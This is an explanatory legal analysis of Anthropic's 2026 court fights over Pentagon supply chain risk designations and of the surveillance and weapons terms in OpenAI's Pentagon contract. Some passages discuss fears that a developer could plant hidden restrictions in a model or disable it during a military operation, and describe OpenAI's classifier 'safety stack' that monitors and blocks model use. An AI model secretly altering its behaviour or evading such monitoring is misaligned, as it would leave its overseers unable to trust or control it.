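A plaintiff claiming retaliation has to prove that the First Amendment protects its speech or conduct, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech or conduct was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the second point.

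On the first, it argued that Anthropic's speech was not at issue. In its view, Anthropic had refused a contract term, which is commercial conduct, and could not turn a business disagreement into a constitutional case by talking about it in public. This is a serious argument, because the two red lines were contract clauses, and a supplier with no public opinions about AI could have insisted on the same ones.

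Lin replied that Anthropic was speaking when it explained its restrictions and the reasons for them, whether to officials or the public. She relied on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognized that contract negotiations can involve matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court had also said that the First Amendment still applies when officials suppress speech by targeting business relationships. But her reasoning supports protection for Anthropic's explanation more clearly than for its refusal. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Much of the case therefore depended on why officials had gone further.

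Trump and his officials had left a lot of evidence that they were punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. Hegseth's post accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Both men accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Judge Lin took that phrase to mean public pressure rather than hard bargaining over contract terms, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. Michael's memo also cited Anthropic's decision to "publicly spat with DoW" as a reason to distrust it. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement, and announced the punishment on social media before officials had done the paperwork.

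The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had refused quietly. The government pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after he rejected the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this account, because he issued it two days before Amodei's statement and Anthropic could have met it by accepting the clause.

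Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without the government treating them as a risk, and even the ultimatum came after the press had covered the dispute. The government's lawyers also claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, which Lin took as a concession that signing would not have prevented the blacklisting.

That last point is weak, because Hegseth had said that signing would save it. The rest of the evidence shows that the publicity angered officials, but it does not rule out that Hegseth simply wanted the clause and chose the harshest penalty available. An appeals court could accept that explanation and still strike down the designation, because Section 3252 does not let the secretary use a designation as a bargaining tool.

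### The rule for contractors' speech

The government also wanted Lin to use the balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). *Pickering* was about a public employee, but *Umbehr* applies its test to contractors' speech. The test would have helped the Pentagon because national security weighs heavily in it.

Lin held that *Pickering* covers decisions like an employer's, such as ending or refusing to award a contract. An ordinary customer cannot ban a supplier from the entire federal government or forbid other companies to trade with it. She also thought officials were trying to make a public example of Anthropic, which would affect what other companies dared to say.

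*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), which followed the July 30 hearing live, reports that government lawyer James Harlow objected to the judge's distinction between contractual and "sovereign" power, arguing that everything the government does is sovereign in some sense. He wanted her to assess each official's action separately, which would have helped the Pentagon because the formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. But Harlow conceded that *Pickering* would probably not cover a boycott unrelated to government contracts.

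Lin asked Harlow to imagine that the government canceled the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, saying it no longer trusted them. Harlow said *Pickering* would still apply, and that whether the cancellations were constitutional would depend on the facts the government could present. In her ruling, Lin cited his reluctance to answer a similar question clearly as a sign of where the government's argument could lead.

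Lin applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result. Protecting military systems from a tampered model is a legitimate interest, but Trump's order also covered agencies with no role in national security. Officials had also kept talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cybersecurity work. Harlow objected that these discussions came after the designation and were outside the official record. She allowed them as evidence of motive, because a constitutional claim is not limited to that record.

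The Ninth Circuit had recently been more receptive to a national security justification. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), it found that hostile remarks in talking points accompanying an executive order did not prove retaliation, because the government would have issued the order anyway. Lin said that case was different because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the directives themselves. The government would have reason to cite the case on appeal.

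### No warning and no hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. To invoke this protection over damage to its reputation, a plaintiff must also have lost something it has a legal right to, a requirement lawyers call the "stigma-plus" test.

The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1971 to a law that let officials publicly name excessive drinkers and ban liquor sales to them. Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied it to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". Lin found that Anthropic had a similar claim because the government had officially called it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

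The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, because its revenue grew in the spring, and that some agencies had been slow to obey Trump. Lin gave the revenue little weight because the growth followed her injunction. She judged the orders by what they told agencies to do.

The Pentagon controlled when it installed new versions of Claude, so it had time to hear from Anthropic before designating it. A hearing afterwards is normally enough only in an emergency, for example if a suspected terrorist group might move its money. The government did have a better argument about timing, since Anthropic could ask the Pentagon to reconsider within 30 days or sue. Section 3252 also allows the secretary to withhold information about a designation, but the Pentagon could not plausibly claim a need for secrecy after filing the whole record on the court's public docket.

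A hearing might also have changed the decision. In his memo, Michael assumed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and the company could easily have corrected him.

### Did Anthropic fit the statute?

The government had stopped defending the legality of Hegseth's ban on contractors. It argued instead that because his social media post exceeded his powers, the court should not treat it as a final decision, the only kind the APA generally lets courts review. Lin pointed to the words "effective immediately" and "final" in the post. The Pentagon could also have enforced the ban quietly by giving future contracts to other companies.

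The designation was harder to strike down because it rested on a statute. Lin rejected Michael's argument that restrictive contract terms were enough to make Anthropic a supply chain risk. She held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not a covert act.

In court, the government relied more on a prediction that Anthropic, having publicly opposed the Pentagon and questioned a military operation, might tamper with a later model. It argued that judges should defer to defense officials on such risks. Harlow contrasted Claude with a rifle, which the military can take apart to check how it was made, and argued that each new version of a model was another opportunity to add a hidden restriction.

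Lin asked whether this was so different from drones, since a manufacturer could hide self-destruct software in one shipment. Harlow said AI models were much harder to inspect than even ordinary software. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, answered that this was true of every frontier developer's models.

Harlow accepted that the Pentagon needed "articulable facts" about Anthropic beyond distrust. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the clause, the executive's question about an operation, the company's disclosure of the negotiations, and internal criticism of the department's leaders. He also cited the prompts commercial Claude had refused at the CDC as an example of what a hidden restriction might do in combat.

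Even after deferring to the department's expertise, Lin found that these facts gave no reason to expect sabotage, though they might well make a customer choose another supplier. She reasoned that the limits in the statute would mean nothing if an official could designate any company he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

### The missing steps

The Pentagon had also not followed some required procedures. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of milder measures, and Michael wrote a risk assessment that another official was supposed to write.

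According to the District Court, the government conceded these errors but called them harmless, arguing that there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". This defense was awkward because it suggested that no assessment could have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin replied that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect, and that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

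The government objected that milder measures would not have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor. But Michael had not given this reason in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already appear to address risky subcontractors.

Finally, Lin found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for a decision without reasonable grounds. Agencies must give their real reasons, and she thought the Pentagon had written its reasons to justify what Hegseth had already announced. Apart from the February 27 posts, the only earlier document offered in support was a contractor's report from February 26, which contained no evidence of the supposed risks.

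The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reconsider a policy even though officials already preferred a particular outcome. That agency had spent six weeks on its decision, whereas Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth's post.

His explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, he told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers told Lin that access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". She considered this shift and Michael's "very close" email to Amodei the day after the designation to be evidence of a pretext.

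### What the government won

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. Anthropic argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution allowed him to ban one company's products across the government, but it mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the constitutional authority, though she did not rule that he had it.

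Lin found that the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors violated both the APA and the Constitution, but ruled against Trump's government-wide ban only on First and Fifth Amendment grounds. If a higher court rejected both constitutional findings, that ban could return even if the Section 3252 designation did not.

The government also won some claims about individual agencies. The agencies had argued that removing Claude was "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected this argument for the Pentagon and eight others, including the Treasury and the State Department. But she found no final decision by Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA or the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Anthropic lost its claim that these five had acted without legal authority. She also ruled for four defendants that had taken no part in the ban, including the Social Security Administration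 and the Federal Reserve Board.

### The remedy and the appeal

Lin set out the remedy in a separate order, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She declared the government's actions illegal and barred it from enforcing the directives. She also struck down the designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order.

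The government had asked Lin to leave the designation in force while the Pentagon corrected any mistakes, and said it would probably make the same decision again. Lin refused because the errors went beyond procedure. She sent the matter back to the Pentagon, which can try again, though Mongan had told her that he saw no lawful way for it to succeed. The government can also still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy other models. Lin denied the government's request to delay the judgment for seven days because it had complied with her first injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

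On September 3, Michael wrote that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This was true and did not defy the court, because Lin had no power over the separate designation under Section 4713. The department likewise told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Anthropic's victory therefore helped it more with civilian agencies, and with companies worried by Hegseth's post, than with the Pentagon.

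The government's April appeal was still open at the Ninth Circuit in October. The court had paused it until the D.C. Circuit resolved the other case, after which the government would have 21 days to propose what should happen next. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that request was still pending in mid-November. It is unclear whether the 21 days have started.

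That appeal may no longer matter much, because it concerns the March injunction, which the August judgment replaced. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, in this case until October 26. A week before that date, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed only the April appeal.

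## Why did the D.C. Circuit uphold the other designation?

Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review a designation under Section 4713, so Anthropic filed a petition there on March 9, the same day it sued in San Francisco. The court refused to suspend the designation in April, heard argument in May and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that a company can be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law without intending harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

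### The refusal of a stay

On March 11 Anthropic asked the court for a stay, which would have suspended the designation until the judges decided the case. The company warned that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was demanding up to six more months of Claude while forbidding its contractors to use the model.

A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers whether the petitioner is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without one, and how a stay would affect the other side and the public. The D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's request on April 8 without predicting who would win. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found little precedent on them.

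The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost business from the government even if it won. But they thought the harm was mainly financial and fairly limited. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of customers, and had told employees that the public saw them "as the heroes". Anthropic also had not shown that the designation was discouraging it from speaking.

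The judges gave more weight to the military's interests. They wrote that a stay would force it to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a major conflict. This seems overstated, because the Pentagon could still have ended its own agreement and had contractors replace Claude by ordinary means, as Judge Lin's injunction had allowed two weeks earlier. Those means might have been slower, though, and the judges did not want to manage the process.

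The judges did agree to decide the case quickly. They told both sides to address whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the Pentagon had taken any specific action the court could review, and whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. The majority's answer to the last question became an important part of the ruling.

### The argument in May

Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one, from Joel Thayer, supported the government.

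The hearing on May 19 went less well for the company. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). They suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might justify the designation. Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

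The government argued that the military and its vendors could not depend on a company that might withdraw its product at any time because of its "ideological" views. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was meanwhile working out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, against cyber threats.

After Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider the designation, the court ordered more briefs, over Henderson's objection. The majority later used his refusal to excuse the Pentagon's failure to warn Anthropic in advance.

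### A risk without bad intentions

Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its function. Anthropic argued that this language covers only hostile acts.

The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the words. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the two most important definitions. The majority read "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires secrecy or a bad motive. A developer that trains its model to refuse a request is controlling how the model operates and denying the user what they asked for.

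Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The text gives this reading some support, because Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the definition's verbs, which suggests that the others do not all require malice. The supplier's reasons may also matter little to a commander whose software stops working during a battle. On the other hand, a general phrase at the end of a list usually covers only things similar to those listed before it, and this list begins with sabotage.

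The majority's definition is also very broad. All frontier developers shape how their models operate and train them to decline some requests. An example in the opinion is that Claude will not help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. If that counts as manipulating a model to deny a function, the Pentagon's other AI suppliers probably fit the definition too.

After this ruling, the law limits exclusions mainly by requiring the government to find that they are necessary and that no milder measure is available, so it matters how closely judges examine those findings.

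### The evidence the majority accepted

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. It cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The majority also cited the dispute over Claude's role in a military operation.

Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" for a model it had already delivered. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority's argument is stronger than Michael's original suggestion that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war.

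But the evidence does not quite match the dispute. The majority used evidence about restrictions inside the model to justify excluding a company that had refused to remove restrictions from a contract. The two red lines existed only in the contract, and the best-known refusals, at the CDC, involved the commercial version of Claude. The two kinds of restriction are related, since a company willing to lose a contract over a principle might also train that principle into its next model. That is a prediction, though, and Anthropic had never done this to the Pentagon.

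The evidence about the military operation was also uncertain. Michael had written that the Anthropic executive's question "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but it had itself put press reports into the record saying it had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 operation to capture Maduro. The majority could therefore cite the company's own exhibits, though these contained secondhand accounts that Anthropic disputed.

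The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over milder alternatives. It reasoned that with a milder measure, the Pentagon would have faced delay, expense and uncertainty while it examined every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. A complete ban also requires contractors to find out where they use Claude, but the Pentagon does not have to judge which uses are acceptable.

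### The missing warning

The majority held that even if Hegseth was wrong to skip advance notice, the mistake was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to change his decision. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's conclusion that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could "no longer show prejudice" from not having been heard earlier.

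This makes some practical sense, because Hegseth would very likely have made the same decision again if the court had sent the matter back over the missing notice alone. But the reasoning makes the notice requirement hard to enforce. An agency could exclude a supplier without warning, hear its objections later, reject them, and then cite the rejection as proof that a warning would have made no difference. An official is also harder to persuade after he has publicly called his decision final.

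Anthropic's Fifth Amendment claim failed for a similar reason. The majority held that because the Pentagon needed to move quickly, it could notify Anthropic promptly and hear its response after the exclusion took effect. The need for speed is debatable, since the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. That need would be easier to defend for new versions of the model or new contracts.

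### Speech or a contract term?

The majority agreed with Anthropic that the First Amendment protects its advocacy on AI safety, and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation if the advocacy had caused it. But it found no causal connection between the two. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the main passage, which relies on the order of events.

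Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon signed an agreement with it in July 2025 and wanted to expand the relationship. When Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Amodei rejected the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas wrote that rhetoric like the insults in Hegseth's February 27 post is seldom a sound basis for judging whether government action is legal. He also noted that Hegseth complained in the same post about how Anthropic did business and demanded unrestricted access to its models.

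This is a convincing answer to the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views on AI, which the Pentagon had known about and tolerated for years. It is less convincing against Judge Lin's theory that officials were angry at Anthropic for taking the contract dispute public. In his February 26 statement, Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticized the demand, so the statement's timing cannot show which of the two provoked Hegseth. Hegseth's earlier ultimatum is better evidence for the government.

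### Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that Section 4713 did not authorize the designation, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim. She argued that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, though a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse misreports her as arguing that it did.

Henderson read the same list of verbs as the majority, but thought that "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" narrowed the meaning of "manipulate". In the passages quoted by CCIA, she took the law to cover "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also concluded from the law's history that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors". Anthropic had written its restrictions into contracts and defended them openly, and she did not think the law was meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement"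 of restrictions that the government dislikes.

She also objected to how the majority's definition would affect other suppliers. Under that definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

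*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had left a record of the threats it had in mind. The Senate committee's examples were all foreign companies. But such examples do not necessarily limit a law's scope, particularly when the law refers to "any person".

Henderson's reading is also awkward because it might exclude from the law a supplier that openly announced it would disable a weapon's software whenever it disapproved of a mission. That supplier would be deceiving nobody, but relying on it would plainly be dangerous. The Pentagon could still end the contract and have its prime contractors use another supplier, but it could not use this statute to impose a broad exclusion.

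### How the two courts reached opposite results

The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, which has a narrower definition. The two courts therefore disagreed less about the statutes than their opposite results suggest. They disagreed more directly about why the Pentagon acted and how far to trust its explanation.

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority | Main reason for the difference |
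|---|---|---|---|
| What was the court reviewing? | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation | The Section 4713 designation | Statutes |
| Does openly insisting on restrictions fit the definition? | No | Yes, where the supplier can control what the product does | Statutes |
| Was a hearing afterwards enough? | No | Yes | Record and deference |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes | Mostly deference |
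| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term | Record and deference |

Lin could reject the idea that Anthropic was "an adversary" under Section 3252 without deciding what "any person" means in the 2018 law. But the difference in wording does not settle the D.C. case, because Henderson applied the broader 2018 law and still agreed with Anthropic.

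The courts also considered different facts. Only Lin was reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, both of which looked much more like punishment than an exclusion limited to the Pentagon's own purchases. The designation before the D.C. Circuit had already been reconsidered, and Anthropic had seen the Pentagon's reasons and answered them during that process.

Deference probably explains most of the remaining difference between the rulings. The majority held that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" when a case involves assessments of national security, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. Lin also deferred to the Pentagon's expertise, but she required facts that made sabotage likely.

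The two courts' treatment of milder measures shows how much this mattered. Lin rejected the government's late explanation about subcontractors, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar one about the difficulty of checking contractors. The Pentagon may have given that reason during the reconsideration, but the majority was still more willing than Lin to accept a broad judgment without a detailed comparison of the alternatives.

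The First Amendment applies equally to both designations, so differences between the statutes don't explain the courts' disagreement over free speech. Lin treated the February 27 posts as direct evidence of the officials' motives, while the majority treated the same kind of language as political rhetoric around a contract dispute. A court reviewing both cases could read the statutes consistently and still uphold one designation and strike down the other, but it would have a harder time agreeing with both courts about why Hegseth acted.

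### What remains in force

The Section 4713 designation still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work. The designation does not stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Lin's judgment still blocks Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's wider ban.

The ruling came four days before a September 29 deadline for the Pentagon and its contractors to remove Anthropic's software from their networks, MeriTalk reported. A victory for Anthropic would have removed a legal barrier to future sales but would not have required the Pentagon to stop replacing Claude.

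### The request to the full court

On October 13, Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their decision, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects to the lack of notice and says the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling.

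Appeals courts rarely rehear cases with all their judges, and a majority of the active judges must agree to it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the D.C. Circuit to rehear this one. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, especially without knowing how often the court left similar rulings alone. But rehearing is more likely than usual in this case because the panel was divided, the law had barely been used before, and the majority's definition could affect any technology company that sells to the government.

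The petition was still pending when Morse's article appeared on November 20. Even if the court grants it, the Pentagon can keep enforcing the designation unless the judges suspend the designation or eventually strike it down.

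## What terms did OpenAI accept?

OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. Its agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the agreement on February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth moved to blacklist Anthropic. Altman nevertheless claimed to have protected the principles Anthropic was defending. Shortly before the deal, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) had reported on a memo in which he promised his staff that OpenAI would keep the same two red lines as Anthropic.

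The next day, OpenAI published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens. OpenAI thought the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified uses of AI, including Anthropic's. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach this deal.

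Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, described the arrangement more modestly, writing that the Pentagon's contracts refer to certain existing laws and include safety mechanisms both sides accept, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He also said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

### The published wording

OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract in February. The red lines in its blog post are unconditional prohibitions, but the matching contract terms have conditions.

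| OpenAI's red line | Contract wording in February | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct" them where law or policy "requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model may not take over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
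| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring with some constraint, and data that does not count as private |

The weapons clause may forbid very little because of its condition. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a person to control each attack. If no other rule does either, the clause does not stop OpenAI's model from directing an autonomous weapon. The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, as the directive already did.

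On surveillance, the February text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules. It also ruled out use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws allow it. EFF, a digital rights group, asked who would decide what "unconstrained" monitoring meant and compared the term to what lawyers call "weasel words". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* pointed out that almost any limit would make monitoring "constrained", and that the Pentagon might not consider data it can buy to be private.

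Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, first claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyze commercial data on Americans at scale. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had already acknowledged buying such data. Mulligan then conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying data, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Transformer reported that neither she nor Boaz Barak, an OpenAI safety researcher, identified the clause that prohibited it.

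### The backlash and the March amendments

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and users started a boycott that helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, attributes the changes OpenAI made next to this backlash rather than to any formal legal review (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

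Fortune (2026) reported that Altman posted a memo on March 2 admitting that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out the previous Friday. He said the company had been trying to calm the conflict but that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He also announced two new clauses.

Under the first, consistent with applicable laws, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using personal or identifiable commercial data.

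The new clauses improved on the February text, which did not mention purchased data, the subject on which Anthropic's talks had broken down. They are also not limited to "mass" surveillance, so on paper they protect even a single American. However, "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents, not everyone in the country.

It is odd that the Pentagon apparently agreed to this only three days after refusing Anthropic a similar ban. The public argument may have softened its position, which would fit Michael's "very close" email to Amodei on March 4. Or the Pentagon's lawyers may have thought the new clauses allowed most of what they wanted.

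The word "intentionally" leaves those lawyers the most room for interpretation. Agencies that collect foreigners' messages expect to collect some Americans' messages too, and they call this "incidental" collection. Tillipman warns that whether a use breaks the clause could depend on how officials describe the task, even if the model produces the same information about the same Americans. Anthropic had raised a similar concern about Claude.

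"Consistent with applicable laws" is also ambiguous. The phrase might reinforce the ban, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman finds the second reading more likely because the rest of the agreement also defines its limits through laws that the Pentagon interprets. But that reading would make much of the second clause pointless, since agencies already treat buying commercial data as lawful. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the parties mentioned purchased data in order to forbid something the law allows.

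The published text does not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but a definition in the contract would have addressed his concern.

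### The promise about intelligence agencies

OpenAI also announced on March 2 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. It published a statement that the department had "affirmed" this, but no contract clause. According to OpenAI's blog post, working with those agencies would require a new agreement, but Altman wrote that it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds easier to arrange.

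Carson did not believe the provision was in the contract, because it would bar the model from urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". She told a member of the public that she was not obligated to share contract language.

The published wording excludes certain agencies, but not intelligence work elsewhere in the department, such as the work of military commands' own intelligence staffs. Poulson noted in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's $3.5 million training contract with Cyber Command was active when OpenAI made the announcement. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict OpenAI's promise.

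### Protections outside the wording

OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the model as on the contract's wording. It runs the model only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. It keeps control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around the model. These include classifiers, smaller models that check what the main model is doing and can block it. OpenAI expects this setup to let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are supposed to provide another check.

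If OpenAI's safety stack works as described, the company has a large advantage over Anthropic, which could neither see nor block the Pentagon's uses of Claude. Tillipman thinks the stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could stop a forbidden use as it happens. A contract dispute, by contrast, might take months or years to resolve.

She also identifies the main weakness, which is that the Pentagon's right to use the system for all lawful purposes will conflict with OpenAI's right to run safeguards if those safeguards block a lawful request. The published text does not specify which right prevails. The department could apply Hegseth's January order to a classifier as easily as to a contract term.

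Altman's remarks at a meeting with employees on March 3 suggested that OpenAI had no firm right to refuse. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told them. He hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon it would do whatever the department wanted. By this account, OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its models being good enough that the Pentagon will put up with the safeguards.

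The role of the cleared staff is also vague. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract papers dated February 27, which the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The papers provide for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system, and the engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Engineers there might well notice misuse, but helping a customer use a product is different from policing the customer, and nothing in the public text lets them stop an operation.

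### Does the contract freeze the law?

OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". If the government loosened those rules, the Pentagon would still have to follow the old ones when using OpenAI's models. This would be valuable because Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09.

The published wording supports the claim only in part. The contract's sentence about testing cites the version of the directive dated January 25, 2023, but the clause on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are only part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times. OpenAI's national security lead said the company "intended" the phrase about lawful use to mean the law at the time of signing, but Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* questions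 whether this would hold. That intention is much less useful to OpenAI if the contract does not state it and the Pentagon does not share it.

Even under the 2026 text of a surveillance law, the Pentagon's lawyers could adopt a new view of what the law permits.

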